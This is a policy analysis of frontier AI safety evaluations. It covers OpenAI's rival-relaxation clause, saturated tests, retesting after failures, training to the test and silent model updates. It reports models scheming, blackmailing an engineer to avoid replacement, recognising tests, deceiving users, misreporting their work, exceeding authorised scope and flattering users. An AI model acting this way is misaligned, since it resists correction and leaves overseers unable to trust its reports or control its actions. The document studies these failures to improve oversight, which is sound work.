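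The argument for the clause is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, strict filters at OpenAI barely slow down an attacker and inconvenience honest customers. Critics expect the clause to intensify the race between AI developers. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune in response to the revised framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions.

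The conditions limit such a race only loosely. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could fall to 45% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself assesses whether this would meaningfully increase the overall risk, which depends on how easily attackers can switch to the rival's model. If that model is free to download, they can all use it already. If the rival sells only to a few hundred companies, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would give many people access that they didn't have before.

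If two developers both adopted the clause, neither could use it to set standards below the other's, so they could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other. But a third developer that had promised nothing could lead both to lower their standards almost to its own level.

The clause is unusual in requiring OpenAI to announce a relaxation, but OpenAI has said little about what the announcement must contain. It could satisfy the wording with one sentence saying that it had adjusted its cybersecurity requirements, without describing the old or new safeguards. It would have to share information to show that it was still more protective than its rival, but it could do that without showing how far its own protection had fallen. The timing is also unclear, because the framework makes the acknowledgement a condition but doesn't say when OpenAI has to meet it. *Our updated Preparedness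 Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the revision, says only that the company would acknowledge the change "first".

A rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI having to acknowledge it. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group could decide that modest safeguards are enough because similar models are already on the market. OpenAI could then say that it had applied its usual standard and adjusted nothing. It might still disclose this reasoning under its general promise to explain its deployment decisions, but the specific duty to acknowledge an adjustment would not apply.

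OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause so far. But the other route requires no announcement, so rivals may still have affected its safeguards. Most of its public decisions in the second half of 2026, including the one to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, moved towards stricter controls.

The clause was still in the framework OpenAI used to rate Astra in September 2026, but the Frontier Governance Framework makes no such exception for a rival's conduct. There, OpenAI says it doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations. The two documents could conflict if a rival released something dangerous and OpenAI wanted to do the same. OpenAI could resolve this in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, but it isn't known whether the clause will remain.

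### Judgement in place of a test

A developer may also replace a test because it has stopped being useful. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that some evaluations can help to rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that answers them all may or may not be able to. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test is saturated. It can't rule out the capability in any of them, so someone has to decide on other grounds whether they have it.

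OpenAI's rules allow for this without a waiver. Under both of its frameworks, test results inform the decision about a threshold, but so does a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Experts may conclude that a model with a worrying score is harmless in practice, or that a model with a reassuring score was badly tested.

Some thresholds depend on judgement from the start. A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. Coding tests give some evidence of this, but the obvious way to find out is to ask the researchers. Their answers would become less reliable over time, because they would have to compare their present work with how they worked in 2024, and newer employees were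 not there. One way to reach the Critical threshold is for AI to produce a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It describes something that has already happened, so no test before a release can measure it.

An example shows what a reader would need to know about such a survey. Suppose Larkfield's next model answers 194 of the 200 biology questions, so the old pass mark of 60% is no longer useful. Larkfield instead asks twenty of its scientists whether the model could guide a novice through the work. Seventeen say no, and Larkfield writes in the system card that "internal experts judged the model to be below the threshold".

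The seventeen may be right. Scientists who have used the model for a month could have seen it fail in ways no questionnaire would reveal, and their opinion might be better evidence than the old test, although all twenty work for a company that wants to release the model. Larkfield set the old test's pass mark in advance, but the survey has one only if Larkfield wrote down, before asking, how many scientists would have to say yes for the model to count as dangerous. A reader would also want to know the exact question, how Larkfield chose the twenty, how long each had used the model and what worried the other three. If managers went back to those three with follow-up questions before counting the answers, the survey begins to resemble a retest.

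OpenAI has been fairly open about giving up pre-release tests for manipulation. When it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said it would stop assessing that risk before release and rely on its usage rules and on monitoring how people use its models. OpenAI restored harmful manipulation as a risk category in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework but has set no risk tiers for it. It describes its approach as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than evaluations before release.

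That approach has some merit, because an influence campaign's effect depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought the risk was hard to evaluate before release and that handling it through terms of service was reasonable. But Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the downgrade was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

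The monitoring can only find harm once people are using a model, so it can't delay a release as the old evaluation could have. OpenAI has said that it replaced the evaluation and why, but it hasn't set tiers that would show how much manipulation it would have to find before restricting a model.

OpenAI describes a smaller substitution in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework. Biological and chemical weapons share a single category, but OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It then uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A system card can therefore report a result for "biological and chemical" capability that comes mostly from biology tests. This is a sensible use of limited time if models tend to improve at both together, but someone who read only the system card might assume that OpenAI had tested the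 two equally.

OpenAI's latest description of its process leaves unclear who makes such judgements. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives a report on every covered model before deployment. In its November 2026 post on staged safety reviews, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording might be softer because there are more decisions to make, and a committee of senior staff can't examine every step in training. It might also mean that some release decisions no longer reach the group. OpenAI could clarify this by naming the reviewer for each stage.

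### Precautions before the evidence is complete

A developer can also add protections when a test is inconclusive. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified Astra as Critical. It still restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

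Developers ordinarily need some evidence that a model is dangerous before they add safeguards, but here OpenAI added them because it lacked evidence that the model was safe. Its Frontier Governance Framework gives this practice as an example of a safety margin. The rule makes a saturated test much less of a problem, because a model that the test can't clear gets more safeguards. It also removes a reason to test less rigorously, since the developer can avoid the safeguards only by producing convincing evidence that they aren't needed. The Preparedness Framework suggests a similar approach to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The developer could assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

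OpenAI was open about the uncertainty over Astra, but "cannot rule out" could describe either a model that had just failed a difficult hacking test or one that had passed every available test and had yet to face a well-defended target. Other developers and the operators of critical computer systems would want to know which, because the second calls for more urgent preparation.

Precautions can also take away the incentive to keep testing. A developer that has already applied its High safeguards gains little from an expensive study confirming that they were necessary, although the study might show that the model was approaching Critical. OpenAI kept testing Astra. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment, which goes further than the framework's promise to use outside evaluators where feasible.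 The further tests led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical in September. If the results had been reassuring, OpenAI could have lifted the extra safeguards, a relaxation worth announcing as clearly as the original precaution.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It then rated Astra, the most dangerous model it had yet assessed, as Critical under the April 2025 version, without having finished the update. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, but the rules intended for such a model weren't ready.

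The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but no halt. In August, before it had rated Astra Critical, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. By September, when it announced the rating, it was also describing the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Whether OpenAI followed the rule therefore depends on when it concluded that Astra was Critical and when it settled on the standard. A system card that gave both dates would let readers check.

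A more basic limit of precaution is that someone first has to suspect the model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI admitted this only after the attack. No system card would have revealed the lack of monitoring beforehand, because developers publish system cards when they release a model, and this one was unreleased.

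## What is a pass worth after a failed evaluation has been repeated?

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release and held the model back in September 2026 because the results were bad. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. How reassuring the newer model's results are depends on what OpenAI did in between, and the same is true whenever a developer reports a good result after a bad one.

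After a model fails an evaluation, the developer can run the same test again on the same model and hope for a better score. It can find and correct a fault in the test. It can work out why the model failed, fix the model and test the new version. Or it can keep training the model until it passes that particular test. A system card could describe any of these as a pass "after further evaluation", but the passes are not equally good evidence that the model is safe.

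### Running the same test again

Most safety evaluations involve chance, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. Suppose a model has probability q of passing a test on any one try. If the tries are independent, the chance that it fails all k of them is (1 − q)^k, so:

- chance of at least one pass in k tries = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose there are 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, and a test that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. If each model gets one try, 95 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has about an 83% chance of being safe (95 out of 115). If each model gets five tries and the developer reports a pass if any try succeeds, practically all the safe models pass, but so do 67 of the unsafe ones. The chance that a passing model is safe drops to about 60%, not much better than the 50% a reader would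 have assumed without any test.

| Tries allowed | Unsafe models that pass at least once | Safe models that pass at least once | Chance that a passing model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 99.8% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | almost 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 53% |

These figures are for a reader who knows how many tries the developer allowed but not how each one went. A reader who knows that the model failed once and then passed should be much more worried. Of the 100 safe models, about five fail the first try, and nearly all of those pass the second. Of the 100 unsafe models, 80 fail the first try, and 16 of those pass the second. A model with this record therefore has only a 23% chance of being safe. The failure still counts heavily after the pass because safe models rarely fail this test. Three passes in a row after the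 failure would raise the chance to 87%.

Repeating an evaluation is fine if every run counts. Suppose the developer decides in advance to run the test five times and require at least three passes. Nearly all the safe models still pass, but only 6% of the unsafe ones do, so a passing model has a 95% chance of being safe. Developers already report some results as a rate across all runs, which includes the bad runs along with the good ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail that engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values.

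Counting the best of several tries is lax when a success is reassuring, as in tests of behaviour or safeguards, but cautious in tests for dangerous abilities.

A second run can add little, as in Larkfield's biology test. The limit was 60%. The first run scored 63% and the second 58%, and Larkfield got its pass by reporting only the second. Together, the two runs had 242 correct answers out of 400, or 60.5%, which is still a fail.

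A failed run may also be an accurate result. If a chemist finds one weak tablet in a batch and then five good ones, the instrument may have misread the first tablet, or the batch may contain some weak tablets. The five good ones don't show which explanation is right. Similarly, a model that deceives its user in one run out of six may deceive people about a sixth of the time. Testers who treat the bad run as noise would then be discarding evidence of the behavior they were testing for.

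### When one try predicts the next

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is often false. A developer can set a model to give nearly the same answer every time, and then five tries provide little more information than one.

A 20% pass rate among unsafe models could mean that each one has a 20% chance of passing any run, as the table assumes, or that one in five always passes and the rest always fail. In the second case, repeating the evaluation doesn't help the unsafe models that fail. If safe models are just as consistent, a model that passes at least once in five runs is therefore 83% likely to be safe, the same as after a single pass. If runs are only partly dependent, the figure would normally be between 60% and 83%.

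Dependence also makes a run of passes weaker evidence of safety. Five passes out of five put the chance that the model is safe above 99.9% if the tries are independent, but leave it at 83% if they are completely dependent, because the last four passes only repeat the first. A developer that reports a thousand passes on almost identical prompts may have learned little more than it would have from twenty varied ones.

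Staff can make the tries more independent without meaning to do anything wrong. They might reword the instructions, change the random seed or switch to a different scaffold, and each change gives the model another real chance to pass. If they stop as soon as the model passes, the process is close to the five independent tries in the table, though they might call it "finalising the test set-up". Readers therefore need to know about the abandoned set-ups too.

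### Finding a fault in the test

A real fault in the test is a good reason to set aside the original result. If a script counted blank answers as correct, for example, the score partly reflected the script's error. The developer doesn't need to run the test again, because it can correct the script and rescore the saved answers. The new score then can't differ from the old one because of chance variation between runs.

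People look harder for faults after a result they dislike. Suppose scoring faults are equally likely to turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. If staff investigate only the failures, they will find the faults that hurt the model and miss those that helped it. Each correction is legitimate, but together they bias the results towards passing. To avoid this, the developer can check passing results as carefully as failing ones and apply any correction to every earlier model that it scored with the same script.

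It also has to show that the fault was large enough to explain the failure. "We found an issue with the grader" could refer to one misread answer out of 200. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains a more useful correction. It gives the date and both scores, 70.7% and 70.6%, for a test called MMMU-Pro, so readers can see that the change is tiny. For a test that decides whether a model may be released, they would also want to know what went wrong and how the developer noticed.

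### Training until the model passes

When a developer changes the model, the earlier failure no longer counts directly against the new version. The worth of a later pass depends on whether the change removed the problem or only kept it from appearing in the test.

Suppose a fix has a 50% chance of working. If the model then passes a test it has never encountered, the chance that it is safe is 83%, as before. But if the developer trained the model on that test, even a model that remains unsafe may have learned to pass it, perhaps 90% of the time instead of 20%. A pass then raises the chance of safety only from 50% to 51%. Training on the test may even have made the model safe, but a pass on the same test can no longer show that.

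A developer can weaken a test in this way without putting its questions into the training data. If staff adjust the training after each failure and use the same score to judge the changes, after enough rounds they will have tuned the model to the test. Saving ten versions of a model during training and releasing the one that passes can have a similar effect. If all ten are unsafe and each independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 89%.

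Outsiders, and sometimes the developer itself, find it hard to tell whether a model has been fixed or trained to the test. A real fix is more likely if the developer found a cause, predicted what the fix would change and then confirmed the prediction on a different test. Improvement mainly on the scenarios the model had failed, after many rounds, suggests training to the test.

An evaluation that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gives an idea of how much the choice of test can matter. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, describes the evaluation, which is based on the incident and in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might exceed its permitted scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reported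 that, across its alignment evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got the opposite ranking in a different test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a simulation, the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. Both results can be correct, because a model can respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. If OpenAI trained Astra on scenarios resembling its own test, the 0% would show mainly that the training worked on those scenarios. If it kept the test separate, the 0% is stronger evidence, but it still didn't predict the institute's result.

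### Claude Opus 4 and Apollo Research

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. It found so much that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card.

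Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought the main cause was that the early version too readily followed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. While investigating, staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that contained such prompts. They didn't think this fully explained the problem, and they made several changes to the training. Early versions, for example, had almost always complied when instructed to help sell sham medical products, but the final version complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models.

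This was a proper attempt to fix the model, with at least part of the cause identified. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version, and said so. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, and concluded from them that the model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models".

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Obsolete's article about Anthropic called it a "strange choice" not to bring Apollo back. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong post, argues that a second assessment would have been worth nearly as much as the first, because testers can miss subtler faults when they attribute everything to an obvious one. However, the post also says that the release was quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that letting anyone test the model sooner had some value.

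Apollo repeated its tests on the model that Anthropic had already released. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published the month after the release, compares the early and released versions on seven tasks. When Apollo gave the model a goal without urging drastic action, or in one task gave it no goal at all, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. The rate fell on five tasks and rose on one. When Apollo told the model that nothing mattered except its goal, the overall rate didn't change significantly, falling on four tasks and rising on three. Even the reduced rate was higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

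So the fix was partly successful, but the results don't quite fit Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic had pointed out that most of Apollo's tests used prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". If too much obedience to the prompt was the main problem, the fix should have helped most on the most forceful prompts, but Apollo found no significant change there. Perhaps Anthropic taught the model to resist plainly harmful instructions but not to resist extreme devotion to a harmless goal, such as promoting renewable energy. Anthropic's comparison with "other deployed models" also looks too favourable, at least on these tests, if it included the Sonnet models.

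The results don't prove that Apollo Research's original advice was right, and Apollo wrote that it was still unsure whether the advice had been adequate or overly cautious. It hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards Anthropic would use, and its scenarios were artificial. It also thought its tests didn't clearly separate whether a model can scheme from whether it tends to. It would now phrase the advice as a recommendation to investigate the scheming and do more safety training before deployment, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

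Repeating an old test makes comparison easier but also gives models more opportunity to recognise it, which is another reason to want fresh tests. Apollo reported that newer models had started to notice flaws in its scenarios, for instance that the file supposedly holding a model's weights was far too small. It had to make meaningful changes to its tests several times as a result. Models mentioned that they were being evaluated and acted on this in their written reasoning in fewer than 1% of cases, but a model could notice without writing it down.

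### GPT-4o and the wrong kind of pass

OpenAI made a closely related mistake with its 2025 update to GPT-4o, although there was no formal failure or retest. The company let good results on some tests outweigh a warning about something those tests didn't measure. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" before the launch. They hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company's other evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which some users try the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it chose to launch. Willison (2025), a software developer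 who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. If a sycophantic model passes a test as often as any other model, a pass gives no information about sycophancy, however many times the test is repeated. The A/B tests may have been misleading, because people often like flattery. Users who preferred the new version could have been responding to the fault OpenAI needed to find.

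A company can't cancel a release every time a tester has a vague misgiving. To judge how seriously to take one, it would need to know how often its testers have such misgivings about models that turn out to be fine. But it can treat the misgiving as a reason to design a test, which would have been less disruptive here than a public withdrawal. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.

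### Asking the staff again

A follow-up to a staff survey can also change a result. Three of Larkfield's twenty scientists thought its model could guide a novice. Suppose managers ask only those three about their answers, and two realise they had misread the question, so the count falls to one. If two of the other seventeen had also misread it and do think the model could guide a novice, the original count of three was right and the follow-up made it wrong.

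Following up on surprising answers is sensible, since people misread questions, but the managers have to ask both groups, or a random sample of both. They should also use neutral wording, because an employee whose boss asks "are you sure?" about one answer will probably guess which answer the boss prefers.

Anthropic needed to know whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing level of protection but that its system for deciding such questions had broken down.

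With 16 respondents, each answer counts for more than six percentage points, so the outcome could change if a few people revise their answers. The published results of any such survey should therefore include the first answers, any answers that changed after a conversation, who started that conversation, and which respondents it included.

### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model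 did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify.

The model was less prone to giving up before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", and this improvement may have contributed to the problem. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles, such as a missing permission, are deliberate. Jain described the balance as difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company would investigate the cause of the regression and continue refining the underlying model.

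GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats OpenAI's explanation that GPT-6.1 had fallen short on staying within scope and telling users what kind of work it had done. This raises the question of whether the new model does better on those two points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports mixed results. OpenAI wrote that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The comparison is again with the last model OpenAI had released.

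Several explanations could reconcile this with the decision to release. GPT-6.2 may have the same fault as GPT-6.1 to a much smaller degree. OpenAI may have fixed the problem with scope, which could have been the more serious of the two. It may have accepted a lower standard. Or it may have decided that safeguards around the model were enough, as it wrote that it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. In that last case, the release might be reasonable even if the model failed the original tests again, but the retest would have to cover the model and its safeguards together.

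Readers could tell these explanations apart if they had the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the two evaluations Jain mentioned. Unless OpenAI names those evaluations, readers can't even tell which of GPT-6.2's results come from the retest.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become more misleading. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on how the model behaves when it recognises a test. With the earlier numbers, if an unsafe model recognised the test 80% of the time and always behaved well when it did, it would pass 84% of the time instead of 20%. The chance that a model that passed is safe would then be only 53%.

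OpenAI was more forthcoming about another regression in the same card, reporting both what went wrong and what it changed, which is more than readers usually get. It wrote that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak, meaning users could more easily trick it into answering requests it should refuse, and that it had adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests in response.

### What a retest report has to contain

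A developer that reports a pass after a failure should list every attempt, with its date, model version, settings and score. The list has to include runs that staff abandoned halfway because the score looked bad, trial runs that they would have counted if the results had been good, and tests of other model versions that they rejected. An automatic log would be more reliable than anyone's memory of which runs were official.

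The report also has to explain what changed between attempts: the test, the model, the safeguards, the elicitation effort or nothing. If staff corrected the test, readers need the earlier result under both the old and the new scoring. If they retrained the model, readers need to know whether the training used the test's questions or similar ones, and whether the fix made anything else worse. For GPT-6.1, a fix for exceeding its scope could easily have brought back the laziness.

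A stopping rule determines when a developer stops repeating a test. A developer that stops after the first pass will eventually clear every unsafe model, after five tries on average in the example above. If the list of attempts is complete, the stopping rule doesn't change what the results imply about the model. One failure followed by one pass still means a 23% chance that the model is safe, whether staff had planned two runs or would have kept testing until it passed. But readers can rarely be sure that the list is complete. If the developer wrote down a rule beforehand, such as "five runs, at least three passes", readers can check the list against it.

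Finally, the developer should run a fresh test, one that played no part in fixing the model, on both the failed version and the new one. If both versions pass, the test may be unable to detect the original problem, and the new version's pass is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. An external assessor could keep such tests in reserve, so that the developer can't train on them even by accident. They are expensive to make and become less useful each time they are used, so it makes sense to save them for results that decide a release.

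Larkfield could report all this in a paragraph. It could write that its model scored 126 out of 200 on the biology test, a fail, and 116 when staff reran the test without changing anything. Staff then found that the scoring script had counted blank answers as correct, and the corrected scores were 115 and 107, both passes. Applying the same correction to Larkfield's previous three models changed none of their results. Following a rule set before the first run, staff then gave the finished model one attempt at 200 new questions written by an outside laboratory. It scored 113, and an older model known to exceed the limit scored 171.

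## Do the published results still describe the system people use?

Even a carefully documented pass applies only to the system the developer tested. The developer can change that system many times after release without renaming it, so a customer who looks up the results may be reading about a version that no longer exists.

Suppose Larkfield's model gives useful answers to 20 of every 100 dangerous biology requests, and a filter blocks 95% of those answers, so one request in 100 succeeds. Students complain that the filter also blocks their homework, and staff relax it until it blocks only 80% of the dangerous answers. Now four requests in 100 succeed, four times as many as before, even though the model and its name are the same and the biology scores in the system card are still correct.

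### How a system changes under the same name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change to a deployed system silent if it materially affects what users experience and the developer doesn't disclose it publicly. Sometimes the model itself changes. Companies that build products on a model usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to a named model. Some names are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer model. The customer's software keeps working, but the answers come from different weights. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it typically moved its aliases to a new version within a week of release, and advised customers to use fixed versions in their products.

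A host can also store the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and may alter its behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall found that the host Together AI stated the precision at which it ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which offered the same weights, did not.

The developer can also change the system without changing the model's weights. It can change the system prompt, the tools or the safety classifiers (the filters that screen requests and answers), retrain the router that decides which model answers a request, or adjust the computing budget, such as how long a model reasons before it answers.

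Developers often choose not to test the whole system that people use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports safety evaluations of the models without system-level safeguards and at their lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI chose that setting to reflect most usage. These tests are a reasonable way to check the models' own behaviour, but the scores would stay the same if OpenAI removed every filter, and they may not apply to someone who chooses the highest setting.

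A name can even refer to two models at once. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant the new version in ChatGPT and the July version in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI explained this and labelled the versions by month, but customers still needed to know which card applied to them.

### What an outsider can verify

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They scored each company on 29 questions about its public documents, terms of service and API. They also used four questions to assess the documentation of seven hosts, which sell access to other companies' models. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, and their scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study, which limited what the researchers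 could check.

The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version that customers can fix in place | 5 |
| Documents changes in a version's behaviour | 3 or 4 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
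| Names a fixed, callable version in its safety evaluation | 1, partially |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

The fourth row has two numbers because the paper's text says four providers and the code beside it says three.

Anthropic's published results only partly describe the system people use. Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, and the API offers that version under a fixed name. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is cautious, but it means that some results don't come from the version customers use.

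The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the question. Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can use public information to trace an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it. Someone who calls claude-opus-4-7 can easily find the matching system card, which is arguably enough. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because the customer still has to trust Anthropic that the weights, prompt and filters are the ones it tested. Very few online services would meet that standard. It is harder to excuse the eight providers that didn't name a fixed version, because they could have done so by adding a line to the system card.

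One rater scored the providers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, without rescoring the providers. A second rater might well have changed some of the borderline scores. The zeros are more reliable because the researchers looked for counterexamples to each one. They stress that a low score reflects missing public evidence and doesn't show that a provider did anything wrong.

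### Tracing GPT-5

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the safety results for GPT-5 apply to the model a hospital uses through the API. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", a model that reasons before it answers, and "gpt-5-main", a faster one. The API offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which dated version it tested. OpenAI published the card on 7 August 2025, so the auditor can reasonably guess that it tested the version with that date, but can't confirm this from the card.

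The problem is worse if the hospital's staff use ChatGPT, where a router chooses between the two models. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models, and it sends people who reach their usage limit to smaller models. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to jailbreaks, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. If the router sent half of such requests to each model, about 3.6% of the answers would be unsafe. If it sent only a tenth of them to gpt-5-thinking, the rate would rise to 6%, even though neither model had changed and both published scores were still accurate.

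ChatGPT also offers a "pro" setting, which gives gpt-5-thinking more computing power by running work in parallel. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety evaluations at that setting because it judged the existing results to be "strong proxies". It disclosed this decision, so the auditor at least knows that the published results don't come from the "pro" setting.

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and published safety results for the new version on 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a deliberately difficult test of conversations with people who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93%. Most other safety scores improved too, though the new version made slightly more factual errors. OpenAI built the mental health test after the original launch and then ran it on the old version, so readers of the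 launch card could not have known about the weakness. OpenAI later made such tests part of its review before release, according to its addendum for GPT-5.1.

The October addendum compares the new version with "gpt-5-aug-15", a label that isn't in the launch card's list of models. gpt-5-aug-15 scored slightly lower than gpt-5-main on all four jailbreak tests, for example 92.6% against 93.4% on non-violent crime. OpenAI may have changed the default model a week after launch, or the date may be only a label and the difference due to chance. Readers could tell which if both documents used a fixed identifier for each model.

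### Eleven models called deepseek-chat

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the model name deepseek-chat in its API for about two years. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the name referred to at least eleven different models.

| Date of change | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | Days until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
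| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | 91, to its planned retirement |

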